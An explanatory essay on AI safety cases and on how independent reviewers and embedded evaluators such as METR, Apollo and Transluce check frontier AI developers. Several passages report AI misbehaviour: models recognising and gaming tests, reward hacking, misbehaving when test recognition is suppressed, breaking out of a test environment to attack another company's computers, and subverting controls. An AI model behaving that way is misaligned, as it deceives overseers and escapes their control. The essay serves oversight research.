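|---|---|---|
| What analysts study | How faults and intended functions lead to harm | What the model can do, and how it changes as developers refine it |
| How they find risks | By looking for hazards in a particular setting | By measuring capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks |
| How they reduce risks | Backups, diverse designs and very reliable critical parts | Evaluations, red teaming, further training and input filters |
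| When they look hardest | Before the decision to deploy | Repeatedly, as the model changes |

McDermid and colleagues want the work on models to inform the work on uses. Developers already know some general ways models go wrong, such as performing badly on inputs unlike their training data. An analyst could turn these into prompts, like the guide words of a HAZOP. If developers trained a car's vision system in France, the analyst would ask whether German road signs have the same meanings and sizes, since size affects how far away the car can detect them. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly suggest new guide words for AI outputs, including "is a lie" and "is biased".

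This division of labour is sensible, but it is still a research proposal, and McDermid and colleagues call part of it speculative. A general warning about unfamiliar inputs is useful only once someone who knows the roads, or the hospital, works out what counts as unfamiliar there. A model's developer cannot do that for every customer, and the customer may know little about how the model fails.

### Trust the model, or guard it

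A team that cannot read a component's design can try to make the component itself trustworthy through careful training, testing and built-in restrictions. It can also assume that the component will sometimes fail, and surround it with simpler parts that prevent a failure from causing harm. Bloomfield and Rushby favour the second approach, though they see a spectrum between the two and think many systems need both.

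Engineers have long had to use bought-in software whose origins and internal design they could not check, so they put guards around it to limit what it could damage. Similarly, a nuclear reactor's protection system measures a few quantities, such as temperature, pressure and coolant flow, and acts if they leave a safe range, without needing a detailed picture of the core. Checking an answer is often much easier than producing it, so engineers can build a guard from conventional parts and verify it by conventional means.

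Guards can also support stronger arguments than statistics can. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a civil reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb because its core does not contain enough of the right material. That argument is stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. If an AI agent has no means of paying anyone, its owner can make a similar argument about theft without knowing anything about the agent's parameters. A spending limit in ordinary code supports an argument that is nearly as strong.

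A guard has to detect danger before it can prevent harm. To stop a self-driving car from hitting a pedestrian, it must detect the pedestrian, and the best available detector is another neural network. Bloomfield and Rushby propose checking the learned guard with layers of simpler or differently built systems, the last of which is conventionally engineered. They also suggest dividing the operating conditions into small, well-defined pieces. Both ideas help when the danger is physical and measurable. Ordinary code can compare two lists of medicines, but it cannot detect whether a chatbot is slowly talking a lonely person into a bad decision.

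AI companies have relied more on the model itself. Bloomfield and Rushby found no mention of strongly assured guards or other compensating parts in the company and government frameworks they examined. The frameworks relied on red teaming to find problems and on adjustments such as fine-tuning to correct them, an approach they compare to a fox guarding a henhouse. The comparison is a little unfair, since McDermid and colleagues list input filters among developers' safeguards, although many filters are also learned models.

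Bloomfield and Rushby think AI assurance might go wrong in three ways, including using weak techniques and addressing the wrong risks. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading developers made safety commitments that Bloomfield and Rushby read as focusing on malicious users and catastrophes. Nobody explained how they had chosen those dangers over others, such as people relying on mediocre AI in ordinary jobs. A company could fairly defend starting with the worst cases, but that would not explain why the frameworks gave no reason for the choice.

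The third danger is poor communication. People who deploy a system need to know why its makers think it is safe, and under what conditions. Otherwise, they may use it where that reasoning no longer applies. One purpose of a safety case is to give them this information.

### What goes into a safety case

The argument in a safety case must be defensible as well as structured, according to the definition that Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, give. A case contains claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the hospital's drafting tool, part of it might look like this:

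- Claim: patients rarely leave this hospital with a list that omits a medicine they need.
  - Claim: the model rarely omits a drug that the record shows as current. Evidence: a test on 3,000 past discharges.
  - Claim: if a drug from before admission is missing, the doctor sees it and decides what to do. Evidence: a review of the comparison code, and a trial with doctors.
  - Claim: the pharmacist receives exactly the list that the doctor signed. Evidence: tests of the locking software.

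Engineers have to explain why the three lower claims are enough to establish the upper one. In this example they are not enough, because a patient may need a new medicine that is in neither the old list nor the hospital's record. Writing the argument down makes this gap easier to spot.

Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a team measured from what it would like to conclude. The hospital measured omissions in 3,000 old cases and wants to know about future patients. To infer one from the other, it needs a theory, in this case the statistical rule for trials without failures, and the conditions of that theory must hold. Bloomfield and Rushby think AI evaluation generally lacks such theories.

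A defeater is a doubt that could overturn part of the case. For example, none of the 3,000 patients may have taken a recently approved blood thinner, or the pharmacists who produced the "correct" lists may have copied errors from the same record. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, the team records each doubt next to the claim it could undermine, and must either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk. The team keeps refuted doubts in the file so that later reviewers can see they were considered.

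Evidence is weak support for a claim if it would probably look the same were the claim false. Suppose a reviewer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous. A safe model would pass a certain test 95 percent of the time, and a dangerous one 5 percent of the time. A pass should then raise the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe from 50 to 95 percent. But if a dangerous model could recognise the test and would pass it 90 percent of the time, the same pass should raise that confidence only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent.

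McDermid and colleagues discuss a proposal to build safety cases for frontier models from four arguments. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it behaves as intended even though it could do harm, or that a trustworthy AI adviser has judged it safe. They doubt that anyone who doesn't understand the model can make a strong argument that it is unable to cause a catastrophe. They are even more sceptical of relying on the AI adviser, which might have the same blind spots as the model, particularly if both learned from the same data.

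Even describing the system can be a problem. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that a team first draws a boundary around the parts of the world it is responsible for. If the boundary is too narrow, some risks go unaddressed, and if it is too wide, the team must answer for things it cannot control. The team then states the operating conditions and usually assumes that people will use the system as intended. Long, a doctoral student among the safety researchers at the University of York, thinks these steps run into unsolved scientific questions when the system is a highly capable AI. This could happen with an agent that writes and runs new programs, because the team would have to decide whether the boundary includes programs that did not exist when it was drawn.

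### Do safety cases mislead their own authors?

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards of assurance. For example, the safety case for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft missed the fire hazard that destroyed one of them in 2006. An AI company has at least as much reason for wishful thinking, since it may have spent a fortune on the model by the time it writes the case.

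The usual reply is that bias affects every kind of safety judgement, and a written case at least lets others challenge the reasoning. An outsider can go through a case claim by claim and look for the weakest, but can do very little with a company's statement that its experts are satisfied. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend writing counter-cases that argue the opposite conclusion. McDermid and colleagues see merit in a similar proposal, in which the developer presents a safety case, a red team presents a risk case, and the regulator reads both.

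I find that reply persuasive only on certain conditions.

The critics need to see the evidence as well as the argument, and somebody has to act on what they find. If only the people who wrote a safety case and their managers read it, bias can easily go unchallenged.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes a more basic objection. The policy Westover criticises would require a company to persuade outside auditors that a model is safe to deploy, and to halt development if it failed. But nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case, even in theory, for a model capable enough to be dangerous. The auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while under heavy pressure to approve, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. Westover also argues that blocking deployment may come too late, and that companies should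 start slowing down before that point.

If Westover is right about the state of knowledge, an honest auditor would reject every safety case for a dangerous model, and the policy would in effect ban such models. Westover predicts that the policy would instead become a formality. That prediction depends on how auditors behave under pressure, so it is more about institutions than about safety cases.

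OpenAI would apply safety cases earlier, before a company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run, which partly answers the worry about stopping too late. In a September 2026 statement, it calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI cannot easily match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. In its initial guidelines, it recommends that companies now document their technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misalignment incidents.

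This candour partly answers Khlaaf and West's complaint that companies borrow the term "safety case" and weaken it. It also means that there is no established standard for deciding whether the documents pass. OpenAI is also attempting something harder than the aviation committee, which left reinforcement learning out of its first standard even for components with one narrow task.

### Can interpretability replace a readable design?

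Interpretability researchers study a model's parameters and internal activity to try to work out how it produces its answers. If they succeeded completely, engineers could go back to tracing faults and repairing them locally. The National Academies expect interpretability, measures of a model's uncertainty, and monitoring during use to matter more for learned components, because the usual methods of checking code may not be enough.

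Explanations can already contribute to the approval of small networks with narrow jobs. EASA's guidance mentions heatmaps, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the output, and methods that extract approximate rules from a network. A heatmap could have revealed that the bear detector was relying on snow. Where developers cannot fully explain a model, EASA expects them to guard it with other safety measures.

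Mathematical proof is another possible substitute. Researchers can prove that some networks will give the same answer if an attacker changes an image by less than a stated amount, but according to the National Academies, these methods cover only very restricted kinds of attack and do not scale to large, deep networks. It is also unclear how anyone would write the property to be proved, because a statement like "there is a car in this picture" has no precise definition in terms of pixels.

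Some language models reason in writing before they answer. McDermid and colleagues treat this written reasoning as partial visibility into the model, and note that OpenAI used it while testing its o1 model to find new instances of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. They add that it is unclear how accurately the text reflects what the model is doing. An engineer reading a program does not have this problem, because the computer executes the program itself.

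Researchers can also intervene inside a large model. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests, the model misbehaved more in some cases. Experiments like this can supply a defeater for a safety case, in this instance a good reason to doubt any assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use.

Interpretability is much weaker as evidence that a fault is absent. Finding that a network relies on snow proves that it has a problem, but researchers who find no such shortcut may just have looked in the wrong place. The thrust reverser team could read every line and confirm that no other instruction releases the lock. To make the same claim about a frontier model, researchers would need an explanation that accurately described its computation and covered all the behaviour that matters, and they would have to check it again after each round of training.

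## What makes a safety analyst independent, and does independence prevent accidents?

Critics can correct the bias in a safety case only if they are free to disagree with the people who wrote it. That freedom has several parts, and a reviewer may have only some of them.

Suppose the hospital in the earlier example wants someone to review the hazard analysis of its discharge-list software. A second member of the team that installed the software would bring a fresh view but answer to the same manager. A reviewer from another department would have a separate line of command, but would not be financially independent if the installation project paid for the review and could cut it short. Someone who reads only the team's report cannot tell what the team left out, so the reviewer also needs to try the software, look at real records and talk to the ward staff. Using a different method would make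 the review more independent still. A reviewer who repeats the team's FMEA will probably repeat its gaps, whereas one who builds a fault tree may find something new.

A safety office can be separate from the projects it oversees and still depend on them for money. In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, concluded that the safety offices at NASA's field centres "were not entirely independent", because most of their money came from the activities whose safety they oversaw. NASA did not change the arrangement, and the problem persisted in 2003, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) on the loss of the space shuttle Columbia.

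Safety standards grade independence mainly by the reviewer's organisational position. IEC 61508 requires an independent person to assess the work when the stakes are lowest, an independent department when they are higher, and an independent organisation when they are highest. DO-178C requires teams to meet some of its objectives "with independence", and more of them for more critical software. In verification, an item must be checked by someone other than the person who produced it, but the checker may be a close colleague.

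An auditor can easily confirm that a company has met these requirements. It is much harder to confirm that the reviewer had enough information or used a different method. An outside firm can count as an independent organisation even if it depends on the developer for its fee and all its information about the system.

### How the US Navy divides power over its submarines

The best evidence that independence prevents accidents comes from SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme. On 10 April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told Congress what the Navy thinks happened. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic technique, on condition that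 testing did not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests that the submarine had more than 400 bad joints. At least one of them probably gave way. Salt water then shorted electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the air pipes used to empty the ballast tanks and bring the submarine up.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later. The programme deals only with whether a submarine can keep water out and get back to the surface if it floods. Other programmes cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

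Sullivan, whose office owned SUBSAFE's technical requirements, described how three parts of the Navy's headquarters share control. The programme manager is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the safety requirements. The technical authority controls those requirements. The safety and quality assurance office audits the shipyards and everyone else who does the work. Before a new or overhauled submarine goes to sea, the programme manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until its concern is resolved. The evidence consists of signed records of each weld, test and part, and the Navy will not certify work without a record, however good the work was.

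This arrangement separates lines of command more thoroughly than a colleague's review would, although everyone involved still works for the Navy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board said that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure. NASA's *NNBE Interim Report* (2002) noted that the Navy made minimal use of waivers in the programme.

### What the submarine record can prove

Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines for reasons other than combat, or one every three years. Between 1963 and Sullivan's testimony in 2003 it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 and had no SUBSAFE certificate. By then the Navy had never lost a certified submarine. At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 in those 40 years. If accidents happen independently, the chance of losing no more than one would be less than 1 in 40,000, so luck is a poor explanation for the drop.

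Other changes are a better explanation for the drop in losses. The earlier period includes two world wars and boats far more primitive than the nuclear submarines of the 1960s, so we can't tell from the total whether losses were already falling before Thresher sank. SUBSAFE also changed the design rules, the control of materials, the records and the training, and every year the people who work on submarines listen to a recording of a hull collapsing. Nobody can separate the effect of dividing power from the effects of these other changes, such as better pipe joints.

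The dates make it even harder to credit the division of power with the whole safety record. Audits began in 1963, but the Navy did not set up the safety and quality assurance office as an independent organisation until 1985. In the 22 years between, it lost only one submarine, Scorpion.

The loss of Scorpion is weak evidence for or against SUBSAFE certification. The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013) explains that the Navy built Scorpion before Thresher sank and had not yet made the new design changes to her when she was lost. Sullivan testified that the evidence pointed to causes that SUBSAFE would not have addressed. But NAVSEA, the naval command that runs the programme, describes the cause as unknown, which makes it hard to know whether certification would have prevented the loss.

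Two later episodes provide more direct evidence. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain and made it home badly damaged. Navy officials told The Day that SUBSAFE was critical to her return. Earlier, in the mid-1980s, audits by the new safety office and a review by senior engineers found that the Navy had become complacent after two decades of success. According to Sullivan, people had begun to treat the standards as goals instead of firm requirements. The independent auditors found departures from the rules, though nobody knows whether any of them would have sunk a submarine.

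### The Nimrod's independent adviser

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had escaped, probably during in-flight refuelling, and reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod's safety case had missed this danger, even though the Ministry of Defence had an independent adviser to check the safety case.

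Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, a project team in the ministry carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published its findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The review's summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

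BAE had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The fatal one, hazard H73, was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read BAE's reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "tolerable". QinetiQ sent a badly briefed representative to the most important meeting, then approved the work without reading any of the reports.

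QinetiQ was a separate company with its own managers, but its staff relied on what BAE told them in meetings, so they had no independent information with which to catch the error. Like everyone else involved, they also assumed that the Nimrod must be safe because it had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave thought this belief had reduced the safety case to paperwork. Nobody reacted strongly enough when a hot-air duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

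BAE responded that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Some doubt about the source of the fuel is fair, because most of the wreckage disappeared. That doubt does not excuse the safety case, since hazard H73 was on BAE's own list and nobody had assessed it properly. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. This is a judgement about what might have happened, but it is stronger than usual because the analysts only had to finish studying a hazard they had already listed.

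The adviser's poor work was one cause, and the ministry's drive to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years was another. Haddon-Cave found that savings and reorganisation had displaced airworthiness as the ministry's priority. If the adviser had raised difficult questions, the ministry would have had little time or money to deal with the answers.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

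In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed shortly after take-off, killing all 189 people aboard. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. Both crashes involved the single-sensor fault mentioned earlier.

The FAA had not checked the whole design itself. Under a programme that Congress requires, it delegates part of its certification work to manufacturers. Boeing employees known as authorised representatives examined Boeing's designs for the FAA and decided whether they met FAA requirements. These employees were different people from the designers, and in this role they were supposed to serve the FAA, but Boeing paid their salaries.

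The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives spent 18 months investigating and published its findings in September 2020. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists five main factors. One was "conflicted representation", the committee's term for these employees' position. Another was production pressure, as Boeing tried to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. In its chapter on that pressure, the committee's *Final Committee Report* covers a countdown clock and a 2016 survey on undue pressure.

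According to AirInsight, the committee found that in several documented instances authorised representatives "failed to disclose important information to the FAA". Business Jet Traveler reports that in some of these instances a representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design. An engineer in that position has to choose between serving the regulator and serving the company that decides their promotions.

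Having the FAA employ all the checkers itself might not have been enough. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). Those experts did not work for Boeing, but their objections were not binding. In SUBSAFE, by contrast, a technical authority that disagrees can stop the certification.

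Boeing also withheld information about the aircraft that was relevant to how quickly pilots could respond to a malfunction. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. The committee called Boeing's silence "inconceivable and inexcusable" but accepted that no rule had required the company to share the information. Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said the aircraft was "compliant and not safe", Good Morning America reported. An independent checker who only compares a design with the rules will approve a dangerous aircraft if the rules don't cover the danger.

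Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, so readers may want to discount its tone, but its criticism of the delegation system led Congress to pass the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA must now approve each employee who acts for it, and supervisors may not interfere with that work. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can change the aircraft's flight path without crew input. These changes address command and information, but the manufacturer still pays the representatives.

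One practical argument for keeping delegation is that the engineers who understand a new airliner best usually work for the company that designed it. The FAA would have to hire a great many people to replace them, and those people would need some way to keep up with the design from outside the company.

### Twenty-seven programmers and the same mistakes

Even people with no ties to one another can make the same mistakes. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the redundant-software experiment mentioned earlier. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine each wrote one of 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system. Each program had to determine from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification, and the researchers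 told them not to discuss the project with each other.

Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all the programs. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the average failure rate was about 7 in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once. For some pairs of programs, the excess was much more than tenfold. One program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures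 had been independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which works in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification was to blame. Experience offered little protection, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

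Avizienis, a computer scientist who had promoted using multiple versions, objected that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the experiment began. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that their programs had failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments for which failure rates had been published. A NASA-led team had also studied 20 programs from four universities, written by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and reached the same conclusion about independence. Shape of Code notes that later studies with human programmers had much lower error rates. Using students may therefore have made mistakes more frequent, but it would not have made them independent.

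In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 entry tests. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on 115 inputs. The researchers found 429 such inputs. Many programs, across all three languages, contained the same geometrical error. They drew a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contained them.

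A majority vote among three of these programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting helped far less with the shared error. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,452 failed at least once, and those that did averaged 416 failures each.

None of these programmers was a safety analyst, so applying the results to reviewers requires an inference, which a finding about testing somewhat supports. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight versions of a program and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that made versions fail together. Knight and Leveson suggested that this is because people who write tests tend to overlook the same cases as people who write programs. A reviewer with the same training as the designers, reading the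 same specification, may overlook them too.

Choosing reviewers who will approach the system differently is therefore more useful than adding reviewers. Knight and Leveson observed that hardware designers work out which failures separate designs might have in common and change the designs to avoid them, rather than relying on separate teams to produce different designs by chance. A company could do the same with its reviewers, for example by giving one the drawings and sending another to watch the system in use.

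### What independence costs

People outside a project usually know less about it. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a 2017 speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave complained that project teams routinely hired consultants with little practical knowledge of the aircraft. Some may never have seen one. The Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, yet the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss had no part in it, and very few knew it existed. A railway inspector had similarly told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that using outside consultants to write safety cases was "completely ineffective".

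Haddon-Cave recommended bringing the work in-house. The regulator and the armed services would write what he wanted to call "risk cases", with a major role for crews and mechanics. He also wanted an independent airworthiness authority. These recommendations are compatible if people who know the aircraft write the case and others judge it, but less so if the regulator helps write it, because the regulator then has a stake in defending it. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, according to *Piper 25*, a speech published by Judiciary UK.

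Outsiders can also acquire the knowledge they need, if someone pays for it. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit research centre, checks rockets for the US Air Force. In 2003 it had 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, and it followed each launch from the first design requirements to the post-flight analysis. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported a failure rate of 2.9 percent for launches that Aerospace verified, compared with 14.6 percent in the commercial sector. The gap is encouraging, but the figures are not adjusted for differences in rockets, payloads or spending per launch.

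A second drawback of independence is that designers may stop worrying about safety once it becomes someone else's job. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking". Reviewers may also relax because they assume the designers have done their part. If each side puts in less effort because of the other, the second check adds less protection than it appears to, and could even make the system less safe.

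The Navy deals with this by leaving responsibility with the people who do the work. In SUBSAFE, programme managers are responsible for meeting the safety requirements even though other offices check that they do, and shipyards must audit themselves before the Navy's auditors arrive. The naval reactor programme goes further and makes safety the job of the engineers who own the technical requirements, rather than of a separate safety office.

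This arrangement needs many capable engineers who are not building the product. In 1998 the Navy began recruiting to replace an ageing workforce. It hired more than 1,000 engineers but gained only 300 overall, because many others left. In 2003 Sullivan told Congress that he still doubted the Navy would soon have enough expertise to oversee its submarine work properly.

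## How independent are the people who check AI developers?

Most of the people who check a frontier model work for the company that built it. They can read the training records, question the designers and test unreleased versions for months. They also depend on the company for their salaries and promotions, as Boeing's authorised representatives did. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses proposed releases and advises the company's leaders.

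Some outsiders check models too. Specialist evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, run their own tests and review companies' risk reports. Governments fund institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and publishes some of its results. It is not a regulator and cannot block a release. The American Center for AI Standards and Innovation has worked with companies under similar agreements. A few organisations want to turn this work into a profession like financial auditing.

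### Ten days with a nearly finished model

Until recently, an outside evaluation usually meant a short look at a model just before its release. METR (2026) describes the terms on which it assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR was not paid. It had access to the model and its visible reasoning for ten business days and ran a few tests. It relied on Anthropic for most of its evidence, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR wrote the first draft of its summary, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text.

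OpenAI's terms that summer were at least as strict. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer safeguards to evaluate and let it read the model's raw reasoning (METR, 2026). But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

METR was financially independent in the Mythos evaluation, but it got most of its information from the developer. QinetiQ was in a similar position with the Nimrod safety case, although METR at least disclosed what it had relied on and ran some of its own tests.

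The timing of outside tests was also a problem. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final model could not have caught this, because the trouble began much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. For example, an outsider who sees only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitoring software was switched on.

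METR had already tried a broader review for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Several developers shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR reviewed each company as a whole, without waiting for a release. It gave each developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

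### OpenAI brings assessors inside

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to bring independent evaluators into the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then pledged "employee-like access" for outsiders on 12 September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work on site: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Each has a different job. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes at length, divides this into four claims for Apollo to test:

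1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Any reasoning behind it would be detectable.

These resemble the claims in a safety case, and an outsider could find evidence against any of them.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. METR sets its own priorities within the limits of that run and the agreed access. It also has a preliminary agreement to test the monitors again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's internal evaluations measure deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will use interpretability methods to monitor and debug training.

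Goodfire's role is the least like an audit, because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares it to contract work and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. The work may be very useful for safety, but Goodfire is not an obvious choice to judge a company that considered buying it. OpenAI's protocols do require assessors to disclose conflicts of interest. They also include cooling-off periods, which normally require a person to wait before moving between a checker and the company it checked.

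### What the assessors may see and publish

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, selected evaluations, safety case documents and many transcripts from earlier runs. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

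Transluce can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Transluce can also take a concern directly to the committee. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

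Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. The second restriction is more serious because the public has no other way to examine those models. The committee will receive the full report, so the findings will at least reach someone outside the company's management.

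Apollo's agreement also limits what it can publish from conversations with employees. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off during an important test, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

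The rule gives OpenAI some protection against rumours and misunderstandings. It also makes documents and logs much more valuable to Apollo than interviews, and OpenAI decides which documents and logs Apollo can read. The right to report a refusal still matters because it lets readers see where evidence is missing.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports this as one of seven principles the company issued in September. A delay with a firm limit is reasonable for a weakness that attackers could exploit.

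### How far short of "employee-like"?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

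OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they can seek official confirmation of what they learn informally.

The dispute had intensified by early December. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If so, Apollo can say little about its third claim, on internal use, and perhaps not enough about training in general to support its first. Apollo had already said that the terms did not meet its own standard for a credible embedded evaluation.

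The pilot still has value, because a year earlier no outsider could search OpenAI's largest training run for failures the company had missed. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily. But Altman promised more in September than OpenAI delivered in November, and the assessors will have to make clear in their reports which conclusions they could not reach.

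### Outside review at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team has six people, who use Anthropic's offices and equipment. Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions. It is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should have the expertise to recognise how an evaluation can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims.

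METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to redact to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid. METR included a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

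Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement if METR is more willing to publish bad news, and some evidence suggests it is. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. But it said the models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic set for this kind of risk.

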